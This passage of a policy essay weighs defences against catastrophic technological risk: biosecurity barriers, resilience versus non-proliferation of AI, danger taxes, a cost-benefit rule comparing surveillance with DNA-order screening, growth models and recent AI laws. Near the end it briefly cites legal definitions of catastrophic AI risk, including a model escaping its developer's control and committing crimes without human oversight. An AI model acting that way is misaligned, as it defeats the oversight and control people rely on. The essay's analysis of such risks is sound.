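The researcher Carl Shulman took the idea of defence further in a 2020 essay, *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, which Nielsen cites when discussing cities hardened to the standard of maximum-security laboratories. Those laboratories use sealed rooms, filtered air and protective suits to keep germs in, and a rich enough society could use the same methods to keep germs out of homes and workplaces.

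A cleverer attacker doesn't automatically defeat physical barriers. A virus designed to evade every vaccine would still have to travel from one person to another, and a good filter catches particles because of their size and motion, not their genes. But such barriers are hard to extend beyond people and buildings, so they would do little for crops and forests, which mirror bacteria might also infect. Rebuilding the world's cities would also take decades, so Shulman's vision is more useful as evidence that a defence is physically possible than as a plan for the next few years.

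### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Like nuclear non-proliferation, many proposals for controlling AI try to limit a dangerous capability to a few trusted parties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They think governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source.

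Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into revealing a password. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish a criminal from a marketing department. Email filters and web browsers can check who sent the message and where its links lead, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong there rather than inside the model. They also argue that restricting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure and leaves society less prepared if the restrictions break down.

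This argument is strong for harms that happen often and do limited damage. Banks and email companies have become good at stopping fraud because they see so much of it and can learn from their mistakes. Nobody would have the chance to learn that way from a disease that could kill a billion people. Resilience to such a threat requires building defences in advance, and people are much less willing to pay for them when they have never experienced the danger. The argument also depends partly on AI spreading slowly, which is a reasonable prediction for large organizations but less so for a lone attacker, who needs nobody's permission to adopt it.

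Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, combines the two approaches in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A new capability first appears in a few expensive models and then becomes cheap and widely available. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She thinks that trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would be intrusive and would probably fail, but that society can use the buffer to prepare.

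Toner's idea gives restrictions on AI models a realistic purpose, but the buffer may be very short. If open models are about four months behind closed ones, as Epoch AI estimates, a new capability could spread in less than half the time it took to approve a Covid-19 vaccine. Four months might be enough to repair software or tighten the rules on DNA orders, but not to install air filters in every school.

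Governments can start work before the buffer begins, however, because most of the defences in Esvelt's programme would be useful whichever model or weapon came first. The buffer is best used for final preparations, such as distributing respirators from a stockpile, and slower work has to start earlier.

### Whether defence must work everywhere

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence once terrorists have powerful AI. Threats of retaliation won't deter attackers who expect to die, so society would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction that AI makes available, which they call "a very strong requirement". They expect some weapons, particularly biological ones, to be much easier to make than to defend against, and think it reckless to assume that defences will be ready in time.

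The arithmetic partly supports them. If there were six such weapons, and each defence had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all six would work would be only 53 per cent. Even perfecting the five easiest defences would raise that only to 90 per cent, so it makes sense to spend the most on the weakest defence. At present that is probably the defence against engineered diseases.

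But a defence can fail to stop mass deaths and still prevent the devastation of civilization. If respirators and clean air reduced the deaths from a disease from 20 to 5 per cent of humanity, about 400 million people would die. That would be the worst disaster in history, but well below Bostrom's threshold, and the survivors would be better placed to stop the next one. Barnett and Scher judge strategies mainly by whether they prevent human extinction, and partial defences do more to prevent it than their all-or-nothing requirement suggests.

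They acknowledge that accelerating defence could avoid some risks in practice, and that it would be more viable alongside strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies. That combination seems sensible. Bostrom agrees that differential development alone can't deal with a weapon that keeps its advantage over defence even when technology is fully mature. Such a weapon might still have to be banned, but the more threats defence can handle, the fewer bans the world needs, and fewer bans are easier to enforce.

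### Why markets provide too little protection

Companies do not yet sell these defences everywhere, even though they may be very good value. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when a danger is immediate, obvious and falls on the customer. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After three of them crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets.

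Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see, or borne by other people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These protected customers but damaged the ozone layer, a much larger problem that took decades to understand. Car companies long opposed laws requiring seat belts, even though the people at risk were their own customers.

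Protection against pandemics is close to a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a café owner could clean the air for $500 a year. The owner and staff would gain $200 from fewer sick days, while the customers, and the people they would otherwise have infected, would gain $2,000. Society would be $1,700 better off, but the owner would lose $300 and so is unlikely to do it. Countries face the same problem. A country that detects a new disease early and reports it protects the whole world, but it pays for the laboratories itself and may lose trade and tourism. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that countries share such costs through an international framework, though he recognized that some might hold out for a better deal.

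Nielsen advocates "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with everything else technology can do. The market provides only part of that safety, so he looks for ways to change what it rewards. One is a danger tax on AI. This is a Pigouvian tax, which charges sellers for the harm their products do to third parties so that prices reflect the full cost. Governments already tax cigarettes and carbon emissions partly for this reason.

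Setting the rate would be very hard. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000, the tax should be $100 million a year. But if estimates of the added risk ranged from one in a million to one in 10,000, the tax could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. Nielsen notes that even for carbon, where anyone can measure the emissions, the official American estimate of the damage per tonne went from about $50 under President Obama to less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden.

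Nielsen recognizes other problems with such a tax. A model that looks harmless may have undiscovered dangers, as early twentieth-century physics did. Honest users would pay for damage done by criminals. He suggests that companies should also pay for harm done with open models they release, but anonymous volunteers could release a model and pay nothing. For an AI able to wipe out humanity, the correct tax would be practically unlimited, which amounts to a ban. He still thinks narrower versions are worth trying, such as a tax on security flaws, where people can observe and price much of the harm.

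A danger tax would also not help the café owner unless the government spent the revenue on clean air. Governments can promote protection more directly by subsidizing it, requiring it in building codes, or promising to buy a product that does not exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. Governments could make a similar promise for cheap respirators or far-UVC lamps without anyone having to calculate how dangerous a particular AI model is.

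Companies that expect to profit from a defence may also stop opposing restrictions on the dangerous technology. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, began looking for substitutes more than a decade before it agreed to support the switch away from CFCs. By then it was ready to sell the substitutes, and Nielsen wonders whether the treaty that protected the ozone layer would have succeeded if Du Pont had fought it.

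## What governance should assume while the answer is unknown

A government that doesn't know whether the world is vulnerable can make two mistakes. It can introduce surveillance, bans or stockpiles to guard against a danger that never comes, or it can fail to prepare for a danger that does come. Failing to prepare could kill a billion people, but if dangerous discoveries are rare, needless preparation is the more likely mistake, and some preparations could cause a disaster themselves.

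### A rule for comparing the two mistakes

A government can compare the average gain from a measure with its average cost. The measure is worth taking when:

p × e × L > C + q × T

- p is the chance that the world is vulnerable in a way the measure addresses, and that the danger arrives while the measure is in force.
- e is the share of the resulting loss that the measure would prevent.
- L is the size of that loss.
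- C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits that people give up.
- q is the chance that the measure leads to a serious abuse that would not otherwise have happened.
- T is the loss from that abuse.

The table applies the rule to worldwide surveillance and DNA-order screening, both over a century. All the numbers are illustrative. L is $1,000 trillion, or just under $1 million for each of the 1.2 billion deaths at Bostrom's threshold. Surveillance costs $140 per person per year and creates a 5 per cent chance of a lasting tyranny twice as bad as the devastation. Screening costs $1 billion a year and does another $1 billion of harm a year by obstructing research.

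| | Worldwide surveillance | Screening DNA orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the danger (p) | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Share of the loss prevented (e) | 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Average gain (p × e × L) | $50 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Cost (C) | $115 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Average loss from abuse or side effects (q × T) | $100 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Worth taking if p is above | 43 per cent | 1 per cent |

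With a 10 per cent chance of the danger, screening saves ten times what it costs, while surveillance saves less than a quarter of what it costs. Surveillance would prevent far more deaths than screening if the danger came, but it costs more than it saves because the government pays for it, and risks tyranny, whether or not the danger comes.

The last row is (C + q × T) divided by (e × L). If the result is more than 100 per cent, the measure is a bad idea even if the danger is certain. Surveillance would exceed 100 per cent if the chance of tyranny were 20 per cent instead of 5, because it would then cost $515 trillion and save at most $500 trillion.

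Readers can replace these numbers with their own, but the gap between the two measures is hard to close. Screening would still be worthwhile at any probability above 10 per cent even if it prevented only 0.2 per cent of the loss.

### Whether the reason for control is proportional to the probability

Bostrom claims that the strength of the reason for stronger surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability of his hypothesis. This is correct about the left side of the rule, because doubling p doubles the average gain if e and L stay the same.

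However, the decision to adopt surveillance changes only at a threshold. Raising p from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the gain from surveillance to $100 trillion, but the government should still reject it until p reaches 43 per cent. The number of measures worth taking rises more gradually. At 2 per cent only the cheapest are worthwhile, and more intrusive ones join them as p increases. This is consistent with Nielsen's view that governments should consider universal surveillance only if the hypothesis is very likely to be true.

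Bostrom's hypothesis also has no deadline, so its probability is the wrong one to use in the rule. Someone could be 80 per cent sure that a black ball will turn up eventually but think there is only a 5 per cent chance of it within the next century, and a surveillance system built now should be judged by the 5 per cent figure.

e and T are not fixed either. If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism creates people who want to destroy civilization, a surveillance system that turned totalitarian would also stop a smaller share of attacks. And the technologies that would make a black ball likely, such as very capable AI, might also make tyranny more durable, so the reasons for and against control could both become stronger.

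### Probabilities that nobody knows

The rule requires a value for p, and people disagree about such probabilities even for past events. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war between one in three and one in two, far above anything Waltz and Mueller would accept.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, object to this kind of calculation in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that multiplying probabilities by losses works worst when the probabilities are tiny and little is known about them, and that putting a number on a guess makes it look scientific and hides the author's values.

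This is a good reason not to trust anyone's exact figure for p, but a government has to decide anyway, and deciding without a number still involves a guess. The break-even probability is easier to defend, because a government only has to judge whether the true figure is above or below it. Very few people could be confident that the chance of a biological Type-1 danger this century is above 43 per cent. It is much less clear whether the chance is above 1 per cent, and many who doubt that it is would accept screening to prevent smaller attacks.

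Uncertainty about p also matters less than it seems for a single decision. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, its average is about 10 per cent, and the rule gives the same answer as if p were known to be 10 per cent.

Combining tiny probabilities with enormous losses creates a more serious difficulty. In a thought experiment that Cremer and Kemp recount, a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Bostrom has reasoned similarly that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth vastly more than saving a billion lives. A government that accepted this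 reasoning could use it to justify almost any policy.

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't depend on numbers that large. With L at $1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of devastation justifies spending at most $1 million, so no special rule is needed to exclude far-fetched dangers. They would justify vast spending only if L included everyone who might ever live. But a permanent tyranny could ruin the same future, so T would have to grow too. If the two losses are equally vast, ordinary costs no longer matter and the rule becomes p × e > q. Surveillance that prevented half of all extinctions and had a 5 per cent chance of causing a permanent tyranny would then be worth it only if the chance of extinction were above 10 per cent.

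Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility. This would stop a government from planning for science-fiction scenarios, but which dangers it ignored would depend on how finely it divided them. If a thousand separate technologies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10 per cent, yet a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would exclude them all.

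### Precaution on both sides

A precautionary principle tells governments how to act without waiting for good estimates. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version fits the decision rule well, since a measure can be cost-effective even if the danger probably isn't real.

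Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid any activity that might cause a catastrophe until somebody shows it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids everything, including the precautions. It would prohibit research, which might produce a technology that makes catastrophe easy to cause, and worldwide surveillance, which might produce a lasting tyranny. It would also prohibit halting research, since that might leave people without a defence against the next natural pandemic.

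People usually avoid this result by applying the strong version to only one of the dangers. Bostrom's readers tend to apply it to the weapon, and his critics to the surveillance state. Cremer and Kemp recommend the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which counts harm from the response as part of the risk. The decision rule includes this harm as q × T.

### Waiting for proof

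A government could also put off the decision until it knows more, which is attractive when a measure is expensive. Suppose the chance of the danger is 60 per cent, so that surveillance passes the test. Building it now gains $300 trillion on average and costs $215 trillion, for a net gain of $85 trillion. If the government could count on a timely warning, it would build the system only if the danger were real, and the average net gain would be $171 trillion. So waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above about one half.

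For DNA screening, the same calculation favours acting now. If p is 10 per cent, starting immediately gives a net gain of $1.8 trillion, and waiting for a warning that always arrives in time gives $1.98 trillion. Waiting is better only if a timely warning is more than 91 per cent likely, because delaying saves so little money.

Bostrom thinks there might be only hours or days of warning. He adds that governments might even need protection in place before they could convince anyone it was necessary, either because people deny the danger or because explaining it would reveal the method.

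His historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. If governments respond this slowly to a danger everyone can see, a few months' notice of a new one may be of little use. The example is limited because many governments believed nuclear weapons kept them safe, and hardly any would think that about a germ anyone could make.

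A government that acts early may prepare for the wrong threat. If it built a surveillance system for one threat and a different one appeared, the system would already have a budget, and staff and suppliers who wanted to keep it.

### Measures that governments can reverse

The harm from preparing for the wrong danger depends on whether a government can reverse its decision. Officials could relax the rules that followed Asilomar, but nobody can take back a published method or a released AI model. If two options look equally good today, the reversible one is better because the government can change it as it learns more.

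Governance should usually favour pausing research over publishing it, because a pause can be reversed. If the danger was imaginary, a five-year moratorium on one line of research delays progress by five years, but a published recipe for a dangerous organism can't be taken back. A pause has less of an advantage if it blocks the work that would show whether it is necessary. For this reason, a ban on mirror life could last a long time even if the fear behind it is mistaken.

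Some measures are hard to reverse even when the law allows it. Any parliament can repeal a surveillance law, but people who want it repealed have to organize under surveillance. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a crisis with emergency powers and then keep them. They point out that the threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and to expand official secrecy enormously, and that both outlasted the emergency. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, after accounting for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and countries with such powers may differ in other ways, but it is some evidence against assuming that stronger executives save lives.

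An expiry date helps because the government then has to win the argument again to keep the measure, though it would not stop a government ready to ignore the law.

### Whether slower growth would be safer

Several economic models give reasons not to slow down research that might lead to a black ball, even though slowing it is the obvious precaution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that many models treat a world without technological progress as perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it forever. New technology can provide a defence, and a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. The growth rate that minimizes total risk is therefore typically above zero and "may easily be high". If growth is slower than that, speeding it up makes people richer and safer.

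An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), explains part of this through the time a civilization spends at each level of technology. Suppose it has to pass through ten stages, with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If each stage takes 20 years, the total risk is 63 per cent. If research goes twice as fast, each stage takes 10 years and the total risk falls to 39 per cent.

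That works for dangers like a nuclear arsenal, which threatens people for as long as it exists. Bostrom's black balls are different, because the danger comes from the discovery itself. If each of the ten stages brings a discovery with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is about 40 per cent however long the stages last. Moving through the stages faster then raises the risk if it leaves less time to prepare for each discovery.

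The argument about wealth is that people who already consume plenty gain little from consuming more, but still lose everything if they die. On this argument, risk rises at first, as a society becomes able to destroy itself, and falls once it is rich enough to buy safety. In the original version of the paper, Aschenbrenner called the dangerous middle period a "time of perils" and concluded that even a short stagnation could do great harm by prolonging it. But he also found that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

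These results depend on somebody choosing a sensible level of safety for the whole world. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries, however rich, spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Greater wealth also gives a government no reason to worry less about attackers who want to die, since they spend nothing on safety.

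The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for faster growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, and a planner chooses how many years to use it before switching it off. A year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best number of years is:

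1 ÷ 0.01 − 6 ÷ 0.1 = 40

By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, and the chance that everyone has died is 33 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the formula gives a negative number, which means the planner should never use AI. The result is just as sensitive to how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Under another standard assumption, that well-being has an upper limit, the planner stops after about four and a half years and accepts a risk of only 4 per cent. Existing evidence can't settle which assumption is right, because nobody has ever consumed 55 times what a rich person's ordinary income buys today and reported, on a suitable scale, how much better it was.

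Longer lives change the answer more than higher incomes do. If AI halved the ordinary death rate, people would live twice as long on average, and someone who cared only about the expected lifespan of people now alive would accept almost a 50 per cent risk of immediate extinction in exchange. In a note on what he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis", Bostrom makes the related point that if people are already dying of causes that better technology could prevent, more of them die with each year of delay. Both calculations change greatly for anyone who also cares about future generations, because those generations would lose everything in an extinction and gain little from an earlier cure.

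Small technical details can also reverse the advice. In *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to study when a temporary pause makes sense. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for those results, and the corrected version finds that a pause is best in some cases.

Governments can best use the models as an argument against slowing all technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result applies to an equal acceleration across all sectors, so it gives no reason to speed up laser enrichment or mirror biology along with vaccines. Any loss from slowing a technology belongs in C, and that loss is small for a narrow line of research with few uses.

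### Who decides what counts as an emergency

The decision rule treats humanity as a single customer buying insurance. In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, who study international politics, think this framing is dangerous. They draw on the theory of securitization, which describes how leaders move an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival. Once leaders succeed, people accept measures they would normally reject.

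Hobson and Corry distinguish a direct threat, such as an army at the border, from a risk, which is a condition that might allow harm in future. The emergency ends when the army leaves, but an emergency declared against a possible black ball need never end, because somebody can always imagine another dangerous invention. They also ask who gets to speak for humanity. The countries with the power to enforce a worldwide system would probably define the danger to suit themselves, and Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would end up running the system.

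The danger may still be real. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the possibility of nuclear war already puts humanity in an objective emergency, and that the existing international order has failed to deal with it. Hobson and Corry's argument is more relevant to how far we should trust the rule's inputs. An agency that would gain power from a high value of p should not be the only one to estimate it. Adding up everyone's losses also hides who bears them. A minority under constant suspicion could suffer most of the abuse while everyone shares the protection.

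Cremer and Kemp want the public to make these choices, through citizens' assemblies, surveys and a more diverse group of researchers. They argue that varied groups solve hard problems better than groups of similar experts do, and that voters would block extreme schemes because they would have to live with the results. They also object that Bostrom offers only a choice between total surveillance and stagnation, when governments could stop developing certain technologies. For example, after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, a treaty banned the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in the field.

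That complaint is partly unfair, since Bostrom supports giving up some lines of research. The case for public choice is stronger, because nobody can calculate how much privacy is worth. But elected governments passed some of the emergency laws that Cremer and Kemp criticize, so frightened voters can't be relied on to prevent such laws. An assembly also can't debate a danger in detail if describing it would spread the method, and the people of one country can't consent on behalf of another.

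### Fragility without an attacker

David Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that if technological development continues indefinitely, societies will become so fragile that some shock is almost certain to cause a complete collapse. This could happen even if nobody intends harm and every invention is harmless by itself, so it does not require a black ball.

Modern systems depend on one another. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can hit thousands of farms at once. If a system needs all of its parts, and part i fails with probability F<sub>i</sub>, the chance that the system fails is one minus the product of every (1 − F<sub>i</sub>). If each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing,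 a system with 100 parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with 1,000 parts has a 63 per cent chance.

Giving each of the 1,000 parts a spare that fails independently cuts the chance of failure to about 0.1 per cent. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, but he worries that companies cut spare capacity to save money and that designers protect systems only against the failures they expect. He says his hypothesis fails if any one of three assumptions is false: people keep trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, society never becomes so rich that resilience is easy to afford, and weaknesses remain hard to find. All three could be wrong, and AI that is good at finding weaknesses might undermine the last.

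If Manheim is right, civilization could collapse even if a government stopped every attacker. Worldwide surveillance would not prevent this, and if all public safety depended on it, it would be one more system that must not fail. Food reserves, spare transformers and local supplies would protect people against such a collapse and also reduce the damage from an attack. These measures have a higher p in the decision rule than surveillance does because they work in more of the worlds we might be living in.

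### What current AI laws assume

Legislators have already had to choose some assumptions. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

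The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks for companies to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It doesn't define any of them by a number of deaths, and companies set their own limits for acceptable risk. It also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

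Fifty deaths is one 24-millionth of Bostrom's threshold, so people can support these laws without believing in a vulnerable world. The laws make sense if AI might help someone carry out an ordinary terrorist attack. They also cost little and are easy to amend, so they pass the decision rule even at a low probability.

They do assume that developers can find a danger by testing, and that society will survive the first incident and learn from it. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the European code allows up to ten days after a death. Those deadlines suit a failed attack or a small one. If a single release could kill billions, a report two weeks later would be too late to prevent the catastrophe. Reports of near misses could still be valuable because they make a timely warning more likely, and a government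 that plans to delay drastic measures is relying on such a warning.

The laws also target large models. California's applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, a company too small to be covered could eventually build a dangerous one. California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out information already available in similar form elsewhere. That is reasonable for a law about what AI adds, but it excludes a recipe for ruin already published in a scientific journal.
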